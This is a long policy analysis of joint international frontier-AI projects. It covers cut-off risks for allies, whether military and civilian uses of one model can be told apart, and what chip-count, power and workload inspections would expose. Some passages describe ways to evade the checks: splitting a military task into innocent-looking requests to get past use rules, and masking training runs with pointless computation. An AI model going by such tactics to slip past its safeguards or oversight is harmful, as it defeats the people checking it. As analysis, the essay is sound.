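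Galileo also shows that a country joining a shared project to escape dependence on Washington may become dependent on its other partners. China joined in 2003 and pledged €200 million, but the Europeans denied it access to the encrypted signal meant for governments, and it went on to expand its own system. Britain helped pay for Galileo and develop that signal, but lost its place in the secure part of the programme when it left the EU.

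### Who would lose control and who might gain it

No ally can now stop the Pentagon from running an American model on its own network, so a foreign veto over frontier AI would be new. If the United States joined MacAskill's project and agreed to end training outside it, four partners could keep its next model out of service, and perhaps a single partner could switch off the current one. The money and secure chip supply it gained in return might still justify joining, but they would not help officers who had just lost access to their model.

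Allies that use American AI start from the opposite position. In June 2026, Canada, Germany and Japan had no vote on the directive and no kill switch to bargain with. As founders of a shared system, each would have a say on new models and hold part of the encrypted weights. They would still depend on American companies to develop the models, and an American president could order those companies to stop. But that would be harder once data centres in several other countries were running the model.

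Belfield's partnership would give the same allies much less protection against a cut-off, because the data centres would be American and the allies would have no vote. The United States could repeat the June directive as easily as before, except that the allies might withdraw their money. This scheme gives the Pentagon the least to worry about, but it would also do the least for a Canadian or German officer who fears an American cut-off.

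If rivals share a system, the member most likely to cause a crisis might also be the enemy, with the power to cut off the other side's access. China would have strong reason to block a model that American forces wanted for a war over Taiwan, and the United States would do the same to China. A promise not to cut off access would offer little protection once fighting began. The American objection is strongest when the project includes a rival, and the Chinese army could make the same objection.

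### The dependence that armed forces already accept

Many of the best weapons that armed forces use depend on support that another country could cut off. Britain's nuclear submarines, for example, carry Trident missiles from a stock shared with the United States and maintained at an American base. Britain builds the warheads itself, and its prime minister can order a launch without American consent. If the two countries fell out, the missiles already on board would still work, though Britain could probably not keep them in service indefinitely. The danger is real, but it would develop slowly enough to give a government time to negotiate or look for alternatives.

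Owners of the F-35, the combat aircraft that Belfield uses as a model for AI cooperation, similarly depend on the United States for software updates and many spare parts. The Pentagon has denied that the aircraft has a kill switch, but a fleet without parts would gradually stop flying. Frazier reports that by 2025 Canada and other countries had become wary of buying F-35s that would have to be serviced in the United States. Even so, air forces across Europe have continued to fly them.

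Partners have also lost access to the programme itself. Turkey made parts for the F-35 and had paid about $1.4 billion towards its own aircraft when the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Washington feared that the Russian system would collect information about the aircraft. Turkey never received its jets, and the Pentagon had to find new suppliers for hundreds of parts.

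A hosted AI model can stop working much faster than a missile or an aircraft. If Washington stops updates today, an F-35 already in its hangar can still take off tomorrow, whereas a model on a foreign server may stop immediately. This is a good reason to treat AI differently when a military reaches it through foreign data centres. The reason is much weaker if the military holds the weights and has its own chips, because a partner can then withhold the next version but cannot take back the current one.

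The United States also depends on foreign territory for some of its most important systems. Pine Gap, a base in central Australia that the two countries run together, receives data from American satellites used for intelligence and for warning of missile launches. An Australian government could close it, but none has in more than half a century, and Washington still relies on it. American frontier AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. By Frazier's definition, a country has strong AI sovereignty only if everything it needs for AI is domestic, and the United States does not meet that standard either. If the supply of chips stopped, however, existing American data centres would keep running.

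Allies sometimes refuse help when it is most needed. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted on whether American troops could invade Iraq from Turkey. The motion won by 264 votes to 250, but 19 members abstained, so it fell three votes short of the required majority of those present. Ships carrying an American division's equipment were already waiting off the Turkish coast. The Pentagon sent them to Kuwait and began the invasion without the planned northern front. Commanders could still invade because they had another route into Iraq and controlled their own equipment. If a joint project had a monopoly on frontier training and kept every copy of the weights on shared servers, commanders who lost access would have no comparable alternative.

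## Can military use be separated from civilian use of the same model?

A joint project could avoid much of the argument over cut-offs if it did only civilian work and armed forces kept their own systems. Its members would then need a way to tell whether any of them was secretly turning a model for designing medicines or writing software into a military one. Political scientists have studied this problem in earlier technologies, from warships to satellites. Their findings are discouraging for AI, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest.

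### Why some technologies are easier to control

Almost every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this overlap does not by itself prevent arms control. They expect the difficulty of arms control to depend, other things being equal, on two properties of the technology, distinguishability and integration.

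Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, by whether the military and civilian versions are developed separately, by where and how states deploy them, and by how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship of the 1920s had heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needed. Foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspectors.

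Integration is how deeply a state's armed forces and economy have absorbed a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each further use costs little to add. Nuclear technology is important but has few uses and is separate from the rest of the military and economy, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks. An inspector at a drone factory might learn about many products that the inspection agreement does not cover.

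When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), states need close inspection to catch cheating. But if the technology is also used widely across the military and the civilian economy (high integration), close inspection reveals too much sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
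|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Long-range rockets since 1970: limits, at first without inspectors | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| High integration | Aircraft and warships: limits, with restricted inspections or none | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970: no new limits |

The history of anti-satellite weapons best shows how military and civilian uses of a technology can become hard to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contained no provisions for verification. In the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre alongside others and dock with them, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also wreck one. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the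 American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the information inspectors would gather could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. American officials have therefore raised these objections on the record about satellites, but no serving official seems to have raised them about a joint AI project.

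Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart over time. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on missile limits.

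Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because several changed position over time. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The evidence for the dead zone is much thinner. It consists of five cases: cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft, motor vehicles and modern biological technology. Vaynman and Volpe list no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles, and states did sign a treaty on modern biological technology, though without any means of verifying it.

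Another problem is that the study gives chemical technology and modern biological technology the same ratings. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put the biological case in the dead zone and the chemical case outside it. The chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological treaty has none, so something other than the two ratings must explain the difference.

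### Where frontier AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. But their test left out technologies, such as electricity, that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, and they have since described AI as this kind of technology. Their prediction therefore applies the theory to a kind of technology it has not been tested on, so frontier AI needs its own assessment.

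Military and civilian uses of the same model are hard to distinguish by almost every measure. A customer-service assistant and an intelligence analyst's assistant may run on identical weights, produced by the same training run in the same data centre. Converting a commercial model to military use can also be very fast. The Pentagon integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Deployment differs more, because agencies run models on classified networks, but outsiders cannot see inside those networks.

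AI is highly integrated into civilian life. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models. The relevant cost in the theory is that of one more use, which is small once the model exists. AI is therefore not a niche technology like nuclear power, even though training a frontier model is extremely expensive.

Military integration varies more between countries. The American armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier models widely, so the United States belongs in the dead zone or close to it, although some of this use is shallow. A middle power whose forces have barely started using them may be closer to the case of chemical technology, which many civilian industries use but few military units do outside specialised ones. Inspections there would put fewer military secrets at risk. This advantage will probably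 shrink because, according to Pruet and colleagues, general models are taking over work that specialised ones used to do.

### Following one model from training to use

Military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart as a model moves from training to use. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) rates how distinguishable they are at each stage. Hickey wrote the paper at OpenAI, and his ratings are judgements he did not test experimentally.

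In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. A satellite might detect the data centre where this happens from its heat and its demand for electricity and water. These signs would suggest that someone was training a large model, but they would be the same whether the customer was a bank or an air force. An inspector inside the building would learn little more, because pretraining data is so general. Often there is no military purpose to find, since the developers do not yet know everyone who will use the model.

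A model's purpose can first become visible during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for particular work. Hickey imagines engineers using satellite and sensor data to fine-tune an object-recognition model to detect the movement of enemy missiles. Anyone who saw that data could guess what the model was for. But fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than pretraining, so a state with its own copy of the weights could do it in a building that wouldn't stand out in satellite images. The data can also be ambiguous, because a model trained to plan deliveries for a supermarket chain has learned much of what it needs to supply an army.

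An inspector could instead test the finished model. But the inspector would have to think of the right questions, and a model that plans well for a company will probably also be good at military planning. Hickey adds that developers often test civilian uses openly, while armed forces usually test military uses in secret.

To do more than answer questions, a model needs tools, which connect it to databases, other programs or machines. A connection to a drone's weapon release leaves little doubt about its purpose, and Hickey considers military hardware the easiest part of a system to recognise. Most military work with frontier models is less directly connected to weapons. In Maven, Claude helped turn satellite images and other reports into short summaries. An insurer assessing flood damage could connect a model to many of the same kinds of tools.

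The material that users enter often reveals much more. Anyone who could read a request containing an intercepted message or the coordinates of a bunker would know that the use was military. The operator of the servers might be able to read it, but a supplier that has handed over the weights cannot, as Anthropic explained about Claude Gov.

Once a model is in service, its purpose depends mostly on who is using it and what they ask. Evidence of whether a model's purpose is military or civilian improves as the model comes closer to use, but fewer outsiders can see that evidence. A joint project would have an advantage over an ordinary arms control treaty because its own staff would train the model and could monitor its use for as long as the project ran the servers.

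### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions of one model that Anthropic released in June 2026, are the nearest thing to a practical trial of separation. Fable 5 passes some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These requests concern cyber operations, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

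Nachez writes in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the safeguards while the model is running, in a layer separate from the weights. If so, inspectors who received only the two weight files could not tell which model was on general sale and which was for selected partners.

Anthropic restricted use according to the subject of a request and its trust in the user, not according to whether the user was a soldier or a civilian. Mythos 5 went to people who defend networks and run infrastructure, many of them presumably civilians. A hospital's security team might need Mythos 5, while an army clerk could write memos with Fable 5.

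Fable 5's safeguards had trouble separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic said that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. For a service with a million sessions a day, a rate just under 5% would mean nearly 50,000 interventions daily, far too many for people to review. The Amazon researchers found that the safeguards also let through some requests they should have stopped. The June directive covered both models, so the US government evidently did not trust the safeguards to make Fable 5 a separate, safer product. It restored access first to some American users of Mythos 5, which suggests that it had more confidence in known users.

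A joint project could also offer a restricted version of its model to most users and a less restricted one to those it trusted. But this would work only while the project ran the servers, because a member that obtained the weights could run the model without the restrictions. Giving armed forces their own copy, as they want, would therefore remove the project's best means of limiting them to civilian uses.

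### One software flaw, two uses

A detailed record of what a model did may not reveal its user's purpose. In software security, for example, a model might read the code of an email program and find that the program never checks the length of an attachment's name, so a very long name spills over into memory needed for other things. A defender could use this finding to add a line of code that rejects long names, while an attacker could use it to write a name whose extra characters give the computer new instructions.

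Attackers and defenders both need to find the same flaws. A defender may also write the attack, to prove that the flaw is serious and that the repair works. Publishing the repair then shows attackers where to look, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations used an earlier preview of Mythos and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. An intruder could use any of those flaws until the system's owner repairs it.

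Several parties can use the same software flaw. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the NSA's tool leaked in April, and in May the WannaCry attackers used it to disrupt computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. American agencies also have a formal procedure for deciding, after a flaw is discovered, whether to report it or keep it for their own operations.

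Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone, since the capabilities of these technologies are so hard to verify. A joint project could, for example, require members to report every flaw within 90 days of finding it with the shared model. An intelligence agency would then lose the flaws it most wanted to keep. If it kept one anyway and used it, the victim might never learn that the flaw had been found with the shared model. The rule would also not prevent attacks within the 90 days.

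### The comparison with uranium

Nuclear inspectors can measure how close uranium is to weapons grade, but AI inspectors have no equivalent test. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors need for a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations run on fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, whereas weapons typically use about 90%. Inspectors can determine enrichment from particles wiped off equipment. In early 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7% at an Iranian plant where the declared level was 60%, and Iran had to offer an explanation.

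Enrichment level alone does not fully separate civilian from military uranium. Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Enriching uranium to reactor grade also takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade, so a civilian stockpile gives a country a head start. But as enrichment rises above 5%, ordinary power stations have less and less use for the uranium. A few research reactors use highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can keep a list of them.

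Training compute, the obvious measure for AI, does not separate military from civilian use. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP is likely to be more capable than one trained with 10²⁵, but there is no reason to think it is more suited to military use. A drug company and an air force may both want the largest model available, whereas no electricity company wants uranium enriched to 90% for its power stations. Uranium is also easier to track because stealing it reduces the stock, while model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place.

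### Five places to draw the line

The model itself has no clear boundary between military and civilian use, so a joint project would have to draw one elsewhere. The simplest rule would be to refuse service to armed forces and intelligence agencies. This would stop a defence ministry from openly running the model, but contractors and civilian agencies also do military work. When the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's products, even compiling an inventory across its own contractors was complicated. A foreign project would find that harder still because it couldn't compel those contractors to answer. The rule would also exclude military doctors and pay clerks, whom few members would object to helping.

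A rule about applications would be fairer, because it could allow medicine and logistics but forbid targeting. Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon were of this kind. The project would have to read users' requests to enforce such a rule, and a determined user could hide a military task by splitting it into innocent-looking questions. Someone planning an invasion could ask separately about fuel consumption, bridge strengths and tides. A ban on connecting the model to weapons would be easier to check, but it would still allow most of the intelligence work that precedes a strike.

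The project could also keep every copy of the weights in civilian data centres and supply none to classified networks. This is probably the most enforceable of these rules, because secret military work needs a secret place to run the model. Armed forces could still use the project's ordinary service for unclassified work, much as they use commercial software. But the rule would deny them sovereign capability, so it is among those they have most reason to resist.

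Specialised hardware would help separate military from civilian use in field equipment, where Hickey expects military systems to favour durable, secure and reliable chips over the fastest ones. But in a data centre, an intelligence agency can use the same chips as a bank. If a treaty required special chips for military models, a government could hide one by running it on civilian chips.

The remaining option is to restrict dangerous capabilities regardless of who the user is. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 similarly set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10²³ FLOP) than for most other models (10²⁶ FLOP). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hickey suggested in 2024 that AI companies could give vetted researchers access to versions with greater potential for misuse, which is close to what Anthropic later did with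 Mythos 5. For risks such as biological weapons, restricting capabilities is more useful than separating military from civilian use, because civilian terrorists are at least as worrying as armies.

Withholding capabilities works less well for skills that both civilians and militaries want. Long-term planning helps a company as much as a general staff, and a model that could not find flaws in software would be much less useful to the people who repair them. A project could withhold some biology and the most dangerous cyber techniques and still supply its members with a very capable military planner.

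### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments create a boundary between military and civilian AI if the technology does not provide one. They consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed, and recommend an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make AI in weapons recognisable. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

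Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on distinct chips or come from development sites with no connection to civilian networks. Unlike civilian systems, they might also have to produce reasoning that people can follow. Members would audit one another. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to receive the members' military AI or security guarantees, much as nuclear suppliers attach conditions to their exports.

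Companies would have commercial reasons to join the cartel, because governments are large customers and a company outside it could lose their business. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical firms faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention. States could also lower the cost of compliance by providing detection tools that companies lack.

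The paper cites the separation of missiles from space rockets as a historical precedent and attributes it to choices by policymakers. The precedent is imperfect because the separation was a by-product of something both superpowers' armed forces wanted anyway, which was to protect missiles from attack by putting them in silos. A watermark, by contrast, does not make a weapon work better and might help an enemy identify the system. Audits would also tend to find the systems that members had declared, while the main worry is an unmarked system behind a civilian front.

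Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the temptation to cheat but say it might be manageable under certain conditions, including that nobody can keep a secret advantage for long and that cheating brings only a limited gain. Cyber operations fit these conditions poorly, because one undisclosed flaw can give access to an important network and may stay useful for years.

The cartel would appeal to a defence ministry because the ministry could keep its models and decide how to use them. It would give up some secrecy in audits, but no foreign government would vote on deployment. The Pentagon might therefore accept the cartel even if it rejected MacAskill's project. But the cartel is mainly about AI in weapon systems, so it would do little to separate military and civilian uses of a general model in a data centre. For example, a mark on a missile's guidance software would not show which model helped to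 choose the target.

### Rules that ignore the purpose

An agreement can avoid having to separate military from civilian use by limiting an activity regardless of who carries it out. The training limit drafted by Scher and colleagues would apply equally to a weapons laboratory and a civilian company, so inspectors would not have to decide what a model was for. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch" on the same principle, giving them the technical and legal ability to halt frontier AI on demand. Controls on specialised chips would be an important part of it.

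Arms control has used this approach before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional. Inspectors therefore did not have to work out which kind of warhead a missile was meant to carry.

A treaty that forbids both military and civilian use is a good answer to the claim that AI agreements are impossible because the two uses look alike. Vaynman and Volpe's detection problem arises when a treaty permits one use and forbids the other, and it largely disappears when the treaty forbids both. The secrecy problem remains, since someone still has to see the chips. There is also still an economic cost, because states usually want to keep the civilian benefits of a technology and this kind of agreement sacrifices some of them.

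The rule would also have to bind the armed forces, because inspectors could not tell a military training run from a civilian one. If a treaty exempted military data centres, a government could declare any data centre military, train a model there above the limit and give the weights to its companies. An exemption would bring back the problem the rule was meant to avoid. Hickey calls control of computing power a coarse tool because it will often reduce civilian and military capacity together.

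That makes the verification problem a direct loss for the Pentagon. Hegseth's demand for the newest models within 30 days of release can be met only if American companies keep making them. A treaty that limited training would stop the supply even if it didn't mention the armed forces. The limit would also bind the People's Liberation Army, which might make it worth accepting if the Pentagon trusted the inspections.

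Under a training limit, armed forces could still fine-tune the models they have, connect them to new tools and run more copies, and the NSA could keep adapting Mythos. An agreement that restricted this work too would have to control the chips that run finished models, which hospitals and banks also use.

A joint project could also not try to separate the two uses and let every member use the model for military purposes. The draft treaty for MacAskill's plan has no clause on the subject, so it may permit this by default. The Pentagon would probably prefer this to a civilian-only project, but Germany and Japan would be helping to pay for a model that American forces could use in wars those two countries opposed. If China later joined as an ordinary member, as the plan allows, the United States might be helping to equip the Chinese army.

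## What secrets would shared development or inspection expose?

Inspectors who check chips to enforce a limit on AI training may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. A joint project would reveal even more, because foreign colleagues would work on the model every day. Defence officials have resisted weapons inspections for fear of such exposure since at least the interwar years. Their objection in the case of frontier AI is inferred from that record and from how agencies now use the models.

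### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the rarity of such agreements partly to fear of cheating and partly to what inspections reveal. A government can let inspectors in to show that it isn't cheating, but they will also see things that would help their own side in a war.

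In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Let t be the probability that the monitor detects cheating. If t is below some level L, the first state gains by cheating, so the monitor will not trust the deal. Opening more sites to inspectors raises t, but above a level H the monitor has learned so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep its word. The inspected state knows this and refuses to let t go above H. If spies and satellites alone raise t to L, the states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, they need enough inspection to bring t between L and H, which is impossible if L is higher than H.

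L depends on how quickly cheating could succeed and how much it would bring. Suppose a secret programme has a probability p of succeeding in any one round, and success would be worth G more to the cheater than being punished. S is the most that the monitor can offer in return for honesty. Leaving aside the programme's cost, the state stays honest if:

[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G

Inspection deters cheating only if the reward a cheater can expect to lose is at least as large as the expected gain from a secret programme. The monitor will notice a programme that succeeds and may notice one that has not succeeded yet. Suppose success is worth three times the reward lost if caught. If the programme has a 20% chance of success, the monitor needs at least a 50% chance of noticing one that has not yet succeeded. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the monitor needs about an 86% chance. An official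 who expects AI to bring a sudden, decisive advantage will therefore demand near-perfect detection, while one who expects gradual progress could accept much looser checks.

The model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. This assumes that inspectors with enough access would catch any violation, which may be too optimistic for software that a state can copy onto undeclared machines.

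Iraq in the 1990s is the most striking historical case. The office that concealed its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to target him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt.

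Governments also hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power, and it overruled them. A military's claim that inspections would endanger the country may therefore be sincere, self-serving or both.

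### A data centre with a classified hall

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. A company trains and runs commercial models on 90,000 of them, and an intelligence agency uses the other 10,000, in a locked hall, to sort intercepted messages and search for software flaws. A treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, so inspectors want to know what all the chips are doing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the agency's secrets are "colocated" with the activity the treaty limits.

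Inspectors could leave the hall alone, but whether that is safe depends on the treaty's compute limit. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a hall of 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit drafted by Scher and colleagues in about three days, but would take about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP in the draft treaty for MacAskill's project. A treaty with the higher limit could exempt the hall, at least until the agency bought more or faster chips or linked it to similar halls, since ten of them working together would reach that limit in less than ten months.

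If the inspectors do go in, they have four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it can prove | What it might disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How much computing power is on site, and whether any has left | The building's layout and the scale of the agency's work |
| Power records | When the chips were busy, and perhaps whether they were training a model | Surges of work before an operation, and possibly a model's design |
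| Workload checks | Which programs ran, on what data | Intelligence targets, collection methods, unreported software flaws, military plans |
| Staff access | Whether people's accounts match the records | Identities of staff, and who might be open to recruitment |

Counting chips is the easiest form of inspection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to see that none leave. A count doesn't show what the chips do, but knowing which building does secret work would still help an enemy. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The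 national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. But Iran chose that target without any treaty inspectors, so a chip count might add little to what a capable enemy already knows.

Power records can show more, because a training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls. But a cheater could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would expose a determined state. Detailed measurements can also reveal secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes a live demonstration in which attackers worked out the architecture of a small model from its hardware's power consumption. Doing the same for a frontier model spread over thousands of chips would presumably be much harder. Hourly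 meter readings would be too coarse for that, but they could still show that the agency had worked through the night before an air strike.

Workload checks come closest to proving compliance, but they would do an intelligence agency the most harm because inspectors would see its prompts and the model's answers. A prompt that quotes a telephone call reveals that the agency can listen to that telephone, and a target who finds out can stop using it. A request to examine foreign software suggests which networks the agency wants to enter, and the answer may contain flaws unknown to the software's maker. Other prompts, about fuel and shipping for example, might reveal a planned military landing.

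Inspectors could read a random sample of records rather than all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random samples would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. That would be a tiny part of one day's traffic for a company with millions of customers, but letting a rival see 3,200 random documents could be a disaster for an intelligence agency.

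Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need no new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider them the checks that states could introduce soonest, but find their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviewers would also meet the agency's staff, and might notice who was in debt or angry with a superior. Having a neutral body conduct the interviews helps only if both governments trust it to keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives them reason to doubt that it would.

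### Foreign colleagues and the case of Klaus Fuchs

The staff of a joint project would stay for years, while inspectors leave after a few days. Joint development would expose two valuable secrets to that staff, the model weights and the methods used to produce them. The weights are easier to protect. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study on securing model weights, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. The strictest rules could therefore apply to the small groups that need such access.

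Research methods are in people's heads. Current and former laboratory researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If the researchers are right, a country could join a project, learn its methods and leave with most of what it needed, except the chips. Encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, as MacAskill suggests, would not prevent this.

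Guarding the building would expose secrets as well. Spies can pick up information from the electromagnetic signals, sound and vibrations that computers give off, and many of the defences are classified. Harris and Harris argue that only intelligence agencies know enough about such attacks to design a secure site. In a project with China, the NSA would have to leave some weaknesses open or show Chinese engineers which attacks it knew about. Chinese agencies would face the same choice. The problem would be much smaller among the Five Eyes.

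The project would also have to decide whom to trust. An American security clearance can take months or years, and AI Frontiers reports that by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. According to unnamed former officials quoted by Harris and Harris, Chinese intelligence pressures researchers abroad, including some American citizens, through relatives in China. But a project that treated everyone of Chinese origin as a suspect would wrong many people and lose some of its best scientists. A purely American project would face the same choice, but a joint one would also have to rely on other governments to vet staff whose backgrounds American investigators could not easily check.

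The Manhattan Project relied on British vetting for Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined British atomic research in 1941 and began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year. The British cleared him, and in 1944 he arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the scandal damaged talks on renewing British-American nuclear cooperation, which did not fully resume until 1958.

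Espionage at Los Alamos gives counterintelligence officers a strong argument against foreign staff, but at least three of the known Soviet sources there, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were Americans. They spied despite the site's fences, censors and strict rules about who could discuss what. More recently, Edward Snowden took a huge number of files from the NSA, which employs only American citizens. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that it began monitoring its staff more closely and requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. A joint project could adopt the same rules and would need them more, since some of its staff would also answer to another government.

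### Are national laboratories any safer?

Supporters of a joint project can reply that American laboratories already fail to keep their secrets. Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all of them. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including a former OpenAI researcher who described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. By his account, managers left the flaws open for months. Some evidence is public. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly working with Chinese companies.

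Other assessments from 2025 are nearly as gloomy. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls the most advanced American research critically vulnerable to theft. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that it may be impossible to keep weights from a capable state without government help. An expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that they would need at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment to reach even the fourth of RAND's five security levels. The fifth would almost certainly require new buildings. Nevo adds that nobody has a reliable way to ensure that outsiders cannot extract the weights of a model connected to the internet. Laboratories may have improved their security since then, but there is little public evidence that any could now keep out a state that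 made theft a priority.

If China already has the weights, the United States would lose little by sharing them. Harris and Harris come close to saying this when they write that there is no lead to lose until the laboratories are secure. However, they favour tighter secrecy and closer government involvement, and most of their sources are anonymous. Finke estimates an American lead of about seven months, which is also hard to reconcile with their account. If China regularly stole the best American weights, it should be closer behind, unless it lacked the chips to run them or was hiding what it had. Chinese intelligence more likely gets some secrets some of the time. A joint project that included China would regularly give it all of them, along with colleagues who could explain them.

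The laboratories' weak security is a fairly good answer to fears about sharing weights, especially with allies. A new site with government security might well protect weights better than a company does today, even with some foreign staff. Belfield's partnership is designed along these lines. But weak security is a poor answer to fears about workload checks, because OpenAI's failings would not make an NSA officer any more willing to show an inspector what the agency types into a model on a classified network.

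### Managed access and the Joint Verification Experiment

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to check one fact and hide the rest. For the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles. The sensor could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit such changes with making inspections acceptable to both sides, after the United States had dropped its demand to inspect anywhere at any time.

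The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments protect secrets during inspections through a method called managed access. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, and the treaty gives the accused government no right to refuse. But that government may first remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to testing for substances on the treaty's lists, and have inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

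Inspectors have visited chemical plants thousands of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without exposing many trade secrets, as far as anyone knows. The evidence for military sites is weaker, because governments have only practised challenge inspections and no member appears ever to have demanded one. A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) for an AI inspectorate attributes this to politics, since states do not demand such inspections when a great power backs the violator. The proposal would let unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically. A 1998 American law also allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception.

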